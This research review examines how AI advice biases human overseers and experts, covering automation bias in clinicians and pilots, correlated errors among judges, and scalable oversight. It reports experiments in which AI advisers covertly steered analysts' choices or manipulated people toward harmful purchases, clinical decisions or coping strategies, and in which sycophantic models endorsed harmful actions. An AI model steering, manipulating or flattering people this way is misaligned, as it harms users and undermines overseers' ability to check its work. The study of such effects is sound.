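*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 models was still worth about two votes by this measure, and between 2.3 and 6.5 by measures that also consider which wrong label each model chose. Replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker, less similar ones made small panels more varied and slightly more accurate. Majority voting can also waste a panel's variety. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that groups of three models beat their best member in fewer than 10% of cases on one benchmark and fewer than 1% on another, even though every group had the knowledge to do so.

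A panel can also be unreliable when the average correlation among its votes is low. In one simulation by Hossain and colleagues, a subgroup of judges shared a bias and erred together. The correlation among all the votes fell, which raised the panel's apparent number of independent votes from 3.4 to 6, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

The same reasoning applies to people who share an assistant. Suppose 21 people like the illustrative reviewer vote on each of the 100 errors, and all they have in common is an assistant that endorses 70 of them. Their misses then have a correlation of about 0.48, and their 21 approvals are worth about two independent ones. A majority vote misses about 70 errors, more than the 57.5 that one aided reviewer misses, because most reviewers go along with the assistant each time it endorses an error. A majority of 21 unaided reviewers with unrelated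 misses would miss about 17. Real unaided reviewers would do worse because they find the same cases hard.

The result depends heavily on the voting rule. If one objection were enough to block an answer, the 21 aided reviewers would miss fewer than one of the 100 errors, because at least one of them would nearly always resist the assistant. But they would also block many good answers.

Some evidence suggests that AI advice makes people's decisions more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people's choices converged after they talked to an AI, even though its tendency to agree with each person made their choices differ more. Convergence isn't always bad, and the advice also made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. But an organisation that counts approvals as separate evaluations should know how many of them relied on the same model. Jain and colleagues found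 that people's errors in fact-checking only partly follow the AI's, and that partial independence is worth preserving.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example treats the reviewer's miss rates as fixed, but an AI assistant can change how hard people work. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident, though this only slightly reduced the quality of their own judgment. Less effort per case could even help if reviewers used the time saved to check more cases.

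Miss rates also change with experience. Strigini and colleagues expected readers to become either more complacent about the software or better at noticing its failures. Jain and colleagues found that as raters improved with practice, evidence from an AI stopped helping them, and assistance that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A break-even point measured in a reviewer's first week may therefore be wrong a few months later.

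The example also counts only missed errors and gives them all the same weight. An assistant that flagged every answer would have s = 0 and look ideal, but the reviewer would have to investigate every good answer too. A reviewer who misses 20 errors with aid and 40 without it has not improved if the 20 include a command that deletes a company's customer records and the 40 were all spelling mistakes.

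## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

Researchers can measure how often people follow a machine's mistakes. In the usual experiment, people do tasks with known answers, such as reading X-rays of patients whose diagnoses were confirmed by later tests. Some people work alone and others see advice from a machine, and the researchers control or record whether that advice is right. They can then compare people's accuracy with no advice, right advice and wrong advice. Cases that a machine gets wrong are often hard for people too, so low accuracy on those cases shows that the advice did harm only if people working alone did better on them.

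Some experiments compare separate groups. In others, each person answers alone and then again after seeing the advice, which shows whose mind the advice changed. Writing down an answer first may make people harder to mislead, which is an idea behind a technique called cognitive forcing. The second kind of experiment may therefore understate the effect of advice that people see from the start.

### Errors of commission and omission

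In a study of pilots published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined two kinds of error that people make when they rely on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) explains both with examples from the cockpit. One kind, the *error of commission*, is following an incorrect prompt from the machine even though other available information might contradict it. In an earlier flight-simulator study by Mosier's group, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Among pilots using it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

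An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, although other evidence showed a need to act. For example, a pilot lets the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because the autopilot has given no alert, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

An overseer can make an error of commission by approving a faulty answer because a checking tool marked it as correct, or an error of omission by missing a fault that the tool never flagged. Errors of omission may be harder to guard against because the tool gives the overseer no claim to question.

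### Early studies of pilots and radiologists

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the volunteers with the aid had a far lower response rate than those using only the instruments. A related study, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compared performance on identical events and found that the aid modestly improved performance when it made no error.

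Researchers later found a similar pattern in medicine. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, notes that the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Skilled readers may have had more accuracy to lose, because they could find cancers that the software left unmarked. Six readers is a small sample, but Mosier and colleagues likewise found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

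*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong advice. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone, and a real product should be wrong much less often.

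*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) found that good AI support made clinicians more accurate at identifying skin lesions. Faulty support misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

### Recent experiments with clinicians

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from a tool built on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight language model, along with the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to separate the questions that the tool got right from those it got wrong:

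| Tool's answer | Decisions | Physicians right alone | Physicians right after seeing the tool's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

The questions the tool got wrong were also harder for the physicians, even before they saw its answers. The correlation between their errors and the tool's was only about 0.15 beforehand and about 0.49 afterwards, so the tool had made them less independent as well as more competent.

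On average, the tool's answers helped the physicians. If these rates held, the tool would have to be wrong on nearly half of the questions before it stopped helping. But its answers made the physicians less accurate on the 92 decisions where it was wrong, and those decisions would matter most to someone responsible for catching its mistakes.

The tool's sources seem to have mattered a lot. When a physician was right and the tool was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the tool's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did. The numbers are small, and because Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, the two sets of cases may differ in other ways. Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested something similar in *AI Transparency Paradox* by giving medical students explanations of an AI's recommendations.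 In 3,855 decisions by 257 students, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given sound advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three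 cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) did measure how people performed alone. In the study, 259 US clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. An AI model estimated how likely each cause was. When its estimates were wrong, clinicians who saw them made the right decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working alone. Those who saw the wrong estimates chose more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, though the study was too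 small to test that difference.

Jabbour and colleagues also hid the wrong estimates from some of the clinicians and told them that the model was leaving the decision to them. This didn't fully restore their unaided judgment. They failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when working alone. Some may have taken the missing estimate to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this.

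Frequent agreement with a wrong AI can also exaggerate how often it misleads people, because some would have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses both with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Pathologists abandoned a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12 readings, while 477 readings went from wrong to right.

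Those 12 cases are still a substantial share of the readings in which the AI could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The counts imply that the pathologists were right without help in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so the AI misled them in at least 30% of those. Similarly, physicians in the dermatology study gave up 17 of 48 right answers (35%) when the tool was wrong.

### When people and AI do better together

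People usually do better with AI than without it, but not necessarily better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

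The reverse held where people were better than the AI to begin with. In those experiments, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues shows both outcomes:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
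| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, human checks will add least where the AI most outperforms people, which is where scalable oversight proposals most need them. Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when people chose between fixed options, as an overseer does when approving or rejecting an answer. They seemed to gain when people created something, but the gain was not statistically significant.

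Trials with newer models fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both did better than conventional resources, but collaboration did not clearly beat the AI alone. In the dermatology experiment, the tool was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time.

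The experiments may make collaboration look worse than it has to be. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Participants typically had a single session with no practice and never learned which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback on the right answers, and results tended to be better in those conditions. The difference was clearest when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though that estimate is uncertain.

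Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, since none of the experiments randomly varied feedback. Still, people plausibly learn when to trust an AI by seeing where it fails. An overseer may get little chance to do this, because a reviewer who approves a flawed safety analysis might never find out, though they may hear about faulty code within a day.

### Evidence that people rely on AI too little

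In the online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true. When the AI was confident, participants put in less effort and were less accurate than they would have been if they had simply accepted its verdict. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this under-reliance on the AI almost entirely to overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but trusted their own information too much.

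Agarwal and colleagues found that the best arrangement was to let the AI decide wherever it was confident and give people the rest. People improved the results on the uncertain statements, but showing them the AI's estimate there made almost no further difference. This arrangement works for fact-checking with a well-calibrated AI, but it would be risky for oversight because nobody would review the cases where the AI was confident and wrong.

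*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve their average performance, although contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists wrongly treated the predictions as independent of their own readings. An overseer who makes this mistake will be too reassured when the AI agrees, for example when both have misread the same shadow on an X-ray.

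These findings are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. In the dermatology data, there were 219 decisions where either the physician or the tool was right at first, but not both, and the tool was right in 171 of them. A physician who couldn't tell when the tool was right would have got more of these decisions right by always following it than by never following it, but would have caught none of its mistakes. Following the AI can therefore be a sensible way to get more answers right but useless for overseeing it.

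### When the same advice carries a different label

Some apparent deference to machines may be deference to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried.

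Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that the label did matter, but only for errors in one direction. They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that had already been given 5 out of 10. They told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. Teachers could work out the fair mark from a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

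When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points away, or about 14% further, if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

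Teachers corrected an AI's harsh mark less fully than a colleague's. The effect appeared mainly among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, though comparisons between these groups are uncertain. The mark itself seems to have influenced teachers more than whether it was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. Even when it was labelled as a colleague's, teachers' own marks still contained nearly half of the three-point error. If the same pattern holds outside schools, officials reviewing an AI's decisions on benefits might correct wrongful refusals less fully than wrongful approvals.

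### Weak and strong automation bias

The teachers had the evidence in front of them, so they could have gone wrong in at least two ways. Some may never have counted the right answers. Jovchevski and colleagues call this *weak automation bias*, following a machine without consulting readily available evidence against it. Others may have counted four right answers out of five and still kept the mark near 5 because the AI had given a 5. That would be *strong automation bias*, following the machine despite knowing the evidence against it.

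Jovchevski and colleagues compare weak automation bias to negligence. An overseer with this bias could have judged the case well but did not look at the evidence. More time, fewer cases or a better display of the evidence might help, and an organisation can check whether its reviewers open the relevant files. If the workload leaves no time to look, Jovchevski and colleagues don't count the error as automation bias at all, and whoever set the workload seems to be at fault.

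Strong automation bias is deference to the machine's authority. Jovchevski and colleagues mention the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The operators had noticed that some of the displays were wrong but still acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats. Giving such overseers more evidence may not help much, because they already have enough to object. This bias is also harder to detect, since records would show that the reviewer opened every file before approving. Warnings that the AI can be wrong might help, if they lead people to give it less authority.

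Most of the clinical experiments can't distinguish the two forms because they didn't record what people looked at. People can also look at a contrary reading without taking it in, which doesn't fit either form neatly. The dermatology experiment shows another way to fail. Its physicians examined the sources the tool had chosen, and when they gave up a right answer, it was usually because one of those sources seemed to support the wrong one.

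## Experiments in which there is no single right answer

The physicians in the dermatology study gave up correct answers, which could be checked against an answer key, but many of an overseer's decisions have no single right answer. Two careful reviewers can disagree about how cautious a medical chatbot should be, or how much accuracy to give up for privacy, without either making a mistake. If an AI sways one of them on such a question, the influence can't be detected from that reviewer's error rate.

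Researchers measure influence on decisions like these by randomising which option the AI favours. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an adviser argues for option A or option B. With many people, the two groups will have much the same values and experience. If the group that hears the case for A chooses A more often, the adviser caused the difference, whichever option is better. This tests value-faithfulness because the coin flip is unrelated to anyone's values, so the more closely people's choices follow it, the less their own values can have decided those choices.

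### An agent with a randomly assigned preference

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that the AI agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The underlying study, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what.

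Participants spent about an hour analysing data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it, and considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3–4%. But the board hadn't said how to measure productivity, and participants had to make four choices to reach an estimate.

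| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that didn't | Compare the two groups' productivity directly and adjust for other differences |
| Farms covered | Only those that joined | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |

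Some of these seemingly technical choices can involve values. In an invented case, nine small farms and one large estate use the service, and the estate produces as much as the nine farms combined. Productivity rises by 5% on the small farms and not at all on the estate. The average gain is 4.5% if all ten count equally, in which case the board should extend the service, but only 2.5% if they are weighted by production, in which case the board should close it. Which calculation to use depends partly on whether the cooperative cares more about its members or its total harvest.

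A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each participant and each choice. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know any of this.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, but half of their choices would have matched it even if they had ignored the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues show the effect more clearly by reporting that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Assuming nobody rejected an option just because the agent recommended it, about 72% of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

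KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Taking a position first offered limited protection against the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with a position participants had already taken, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

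Experience, education and self-rated expertise didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence either, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. But the study had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

### From small choices to the recommendation

The agent was also randomly assigned a preference about the final recommendation, but its direct effect here was much smaller. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. The agent may also have led some people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate (an effect of 23 percentage points, p = 0.110). Each participant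 made only one recommendation, so these tests had far less data than the test of the four earlier choices.

The recommendations cannot be treated as the analysts' own. In an analysis outside the registered plan, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the four coin flips to predict whether a participant would recommend extending the service or closing it. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An agent that chose how to measure the benefit also strongly influenced whether the benefit passed the board's threshold.

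A reviewer who checks such a report for mistakes will find nothing wrong with these choices, because each is defensible. To notice the influence, the reviewer would have to ask what the result would have been under the other options.

The agent also seems to have made the work much better in other respects. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. But 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) puts the number of analysts who chose to work without AI at 11, so the 55% is only six analyses, and people who make that choice may differ from those who use AI. Still, a cooperative that wanted sound statistics would have good reason to keep the agent. This is a realistic case of the trade-off between competence and value-faithfulness, since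 the analysis has fewer coding errors but reflects less of the analyst's own judgment about what to count.

In ordinary use no coin flip assigns the agent a side, but it still favours certain options. When the researchers ran it without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. If analysts followed this default as closely as the participants followed the coin, and did so independently on each choice, about half of them would make all four choices as the agent did, compared with one in 16 by chance. The estimate of half is probably an upper one, because an agent not told to take a side might argue less insistently. A board that commissioned several such reports might take their agreement as confirmation, although, as with shared errors, the reports would amount to far fewer independent opinions than their number suggests.

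There are other reasons to expect weaker effects elsewhere. The experiment used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistics but not farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. An overseer working in a familiar field might hold firmer views. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so there is less assurance that nobody adjusted the analysis to fit the results. An adjustment could matter for a borderline effect like the 17 points on the recommendation, but could hardly have created one of 72 points.

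### Advisers that work against the user

The coding agent argued for defensible options. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether people would resist an AI that steered them towards something bad for them. The journal *PNAS* published a revised version in September 2026.

The 233 participants each considered three hypothetical situations. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a fight with a friend and criticism at work. Each situation had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. The bad purchases included a product that didn't exist and one with a costly subscription, and the bad ways of coping included withdrawal and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an adviser built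 on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

Every adviser had some information about the participant's personality. One tried to help. Another had a hidden scoring rule that awarded 100 points for leading the person to a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. A third had the same rule and a list of established manipulation tactics.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the two advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds that people preferred a worse option five- to eightfold. The shift reached 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. The manipulation tactics didn't reliably increase the shift. Most participants still called these advisers helpful, though some mentioned in open comments that the adviser might have ulterior motives.

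| Adviser | Called it helpful: purchases | Called it helpful: personal problems | Mentioned ulterior motives: purchases | Mentioned ulterior motives: personal problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The tactics may have made the adviser look more suspicious without making it more effective. Since nobody asked participants about ulterior motives, more of them may have had doubts than these figures show. Participants also had only to state a preference for an imaginary fitness tracker, which is easier than spending their own money on one.

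The experiment's personal problems come closest to questions of values. Researchers can show that a subscription exceeds a budget, but whether someone should vent to a friend or draw up a plan depends more on the person. The shifts were smaller on the personal problems, which might mean that people rely more on their own judgment in such matters.

Professional knowledge doesn't seem to give much protection against deliberate steering. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI with harmful instructions raised the share of harmful decisions among 225 physicians from 2% to 49%. Steering doesn't seem to depend on secrecy either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot that promoted the worse of two index funds cut the share of good choices by almost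 30 percentage points, and disclosing that it came from a bank with an interest in the sale made no difference.

### Suggestions, examples and flattery

An AI can shift people's opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, and others had one that suggested text against it. Both groups' posts leaned the same way as the suggestions, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

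Later experiments with over 2,500 people extended this to issues such as the death penalty and fracking. The results appeared in *Science Advances* (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Participants were unaware of the influence. Neither warning them about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards prevented the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

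Writing assistants matter for oversight because reviewers and raters often have to justify their verdicts in writing. If a tool offers to complete the sentence "This answer is unacceptable because", it supplies a reason while the reviewer is still working one out. The reviewer may accept the wording to save time and then come to believe it.

Glickman and Sharot studied a slower route in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025). People briefly saw a set of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI trained on these answers exaggerated the bias, choosing "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants then did the task alongside the AI. For each set of faces, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Even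 their first answers became more biased as the session went on, so they had learned the bias and not merely copied it.

The question about the faces had a right answer, although it was often hard to see. Another of their experiments tested something closer to a social judgment. People looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, most of which showed white men. Afterwards, when asked which of several people was a financial manager, they were more likely to pick a white man, although no adviser had told them that financial managers were likely to be white men.

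Like the intensive care clinician, people who have picked up an AI tool's biases may keep them when the tool is off. A company that compares its raters' judgments with and without the tool could then find little difference and wrongly conclude that the tool is harmless.

An AI can also distort people's judgment by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or harm. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. They also trusted and preferred the flattering AI. The AI strengthened a self-serving view that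 the person already held and might have reconsidered after talking to a more critical friend. A test that randomised only which side the AI favoured could miss this effect.

### Advice that convinces but changes little

People don't always act on an AI's advice, even when they find it convincing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) asked participants to make a donation decision after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or without discussing it. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers and more often stated an opinion and justified it. Participants rated the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Yet donation decisions were about the same in all three groups.

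Conversely, people can follow advice that hasn't convinced them. An analyst can put yield per hectare in a report without believing that it is the better measure. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether their participants were persuaded or just went along. The distinction matters a great deal for research on people's opinions but less for oversight, because an approval takes effect whatever the overseer privately thinks.

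Cheung's result suggests that a chatbot adviser may not shift a decision much even when people find it convincing. However, the average could hide some influence if the chatbot talked some people into giving more and others into giving less. Randomising which side the adviser favours avoids this problem because researchers then know which direction of change to look for.

An adviser that tries to promote one option can have a much larger effect, as the index-fund experiment showed. Greubel and colleagues also tested human advisers with an incentive to promote a particular fund, who influenced people's choices too, but significantly less than the chatbot did. An overseer who is used to making allowances for a colleague's vested interest may need to make larger ones when the adviser is an AI.

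### Whether deferring to a good argument is a fault

An analyst with no opinion about how to weight farms can reasonably accept a method after hearing a sensible argument for it. People take advice from colleagues this way every day. Working through every choice from scratch would also use up much of the time the agent saves. Accepting the method doesn't count as over-reliance, because neither option is wrong.

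A competent argument for the other option would usually have persuaded the analyst too. When that happens, the analyst's approval shows that they found the option defensible. This is somewhat useful, since a skilled analyst might have objected to a truly bad method. But it shows almost nothing about which option better fits the values of the analyst or the cooperative's members. If the board wanted a person's judgment on that question, it didn't get one, even though the analyst behaved reasonably.

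How much this matters depends on what the person was there to decide. It matters little if the agent picks a statistical method for a board that has no preference, but more if the agent decides whether small farms count as much as large ones, because board members might have strong feelings about that and never learn that anyone made the choice. An analyst who notices the choice can still leave it to the agent, and tell the board that the weighting is the agent's default and that the other weighting would reverse the result, so that the board can decide for itself.

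Deferring to a recommendation is easier to defend when the person has heard the case against it. Courts often adopt one side's argument, sometimes nearly word for word, and people accept this because the judge heard both sides first. The agent in the farming study rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. KIberblick quotes the researchers, who described the agent's influence as "making the case for only one option". If analysts keep their choice after hearing a good argument for the alternative, it is more likely to reflect their values, although a skilled AI could present both arguments and still make one sound better.

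Unaided analysts are not a neutral standard either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on an earlier project in which many teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs about the answer affected which data and measures they chose, and this explained much of the variation in their results. When two AI coding agents were told to hold an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates hardly changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

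So an employer worried about partisan analysts might welcome the agent's influence. A belief stated in a prompt is a weak imitation of a conviction, but the result suggests that an agent can fail to pick up its user's leanings as well as introduce its own. Not picking up the user's leanings is good if they are prejudices about what the data will show, but bad if they are legitimate views about what the analysis should be for, which the person was meant to contribute.

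### What a later account of a decision can reveal

Organisations often ask overseers to record their reasons, hoping to learn whether a person really made the decision. In the farming study, participants remembered most of their choices accurately. But when Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify those choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

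The 15% figure doesn't prove that the other participants were unaware of the agent's influence. Someone who asks an analyst why she used yield per hectare wants to know what makes it a good measure, and the answer is the same whoever thought of it. She may leave the agent out because the question wasn't about the agent. The ownership ratings are better evidence, since participants were asked to compare their own contribution with the agent's, but a person can sincerely make an argument their own after hearing it from someone else.

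KIberblick reports that participants who always followed the assigned side were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else, and that none of them suspected anyone had set the agent's preferences.

People misjudged such influences long before AI agents existed. Requarth, writing in The Transmitter, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices that estate agents saw before valuing a property. The agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, were swayed by the price as much as undergraduates were. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. Experience gave the agents better reasons to offer, which made the influence harder to detect from what they said.

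Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully show its influence. Asking whether the AI was useful is no better. Sabour's participants said that advisers that had steered them towards bad options were helpful, and Cheung's said that advisers that had made no measurable difference to their donations were convincing.

Turner suggests a more demanding standard for his own work. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how other choices might change the conclusions. An overseer who can't do this probably hasn't considered the alternatives. Since the agent could have supplied a written explanation, an answer to an unexpected question in conversation is stronger evidence that the overseer has considered them.

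A transcript of the session can show some of what the account leaves out, such as who first proposed an option, whether the overseer asked about the other one, and whether the reasons in the final report appeared earlier in the agent's messages. It can't show what the overseer would have decided with a different agent. Finding that out requires either a record of the overseer's view from before the agent spoke or a comparison with people whose agents argued for the other option.

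## Experiments with AI-assisted judges of AI output

The analysts in the farming study used an AI to help with their own work. An overseer has to judge the AI's work, often with help from the same model or a similar one. Fewer experiments cover this situation. Nearly all of them use questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell whether the help made the judge more accurate or only more likely to agree with the AI.

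### Sandwiching

A sandwiching experiment compares the verdicts of non-experts using an AI model with those of unaided experts. The name refers to the model's place between the two groups in ability. A hospital, for example, could test whether its receptionists can use a model to check that same model's medical advice, with consultants' verdicts as the standard. If the receptionists come close to the consultants, the way they used the model might also work on future problems that no consultant can solve.

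*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) describes an early version. Non-experts answered difficult exam questions, and questions about long passages under a time limit, while chatting with a model they knew was unreliable. They did better than either the model or people alone, which was encouraging because the method was so simple. Participants mentioned tricks such as asking the model for specific facts before asking for an answer, or asking it whether each option was true or false separately.

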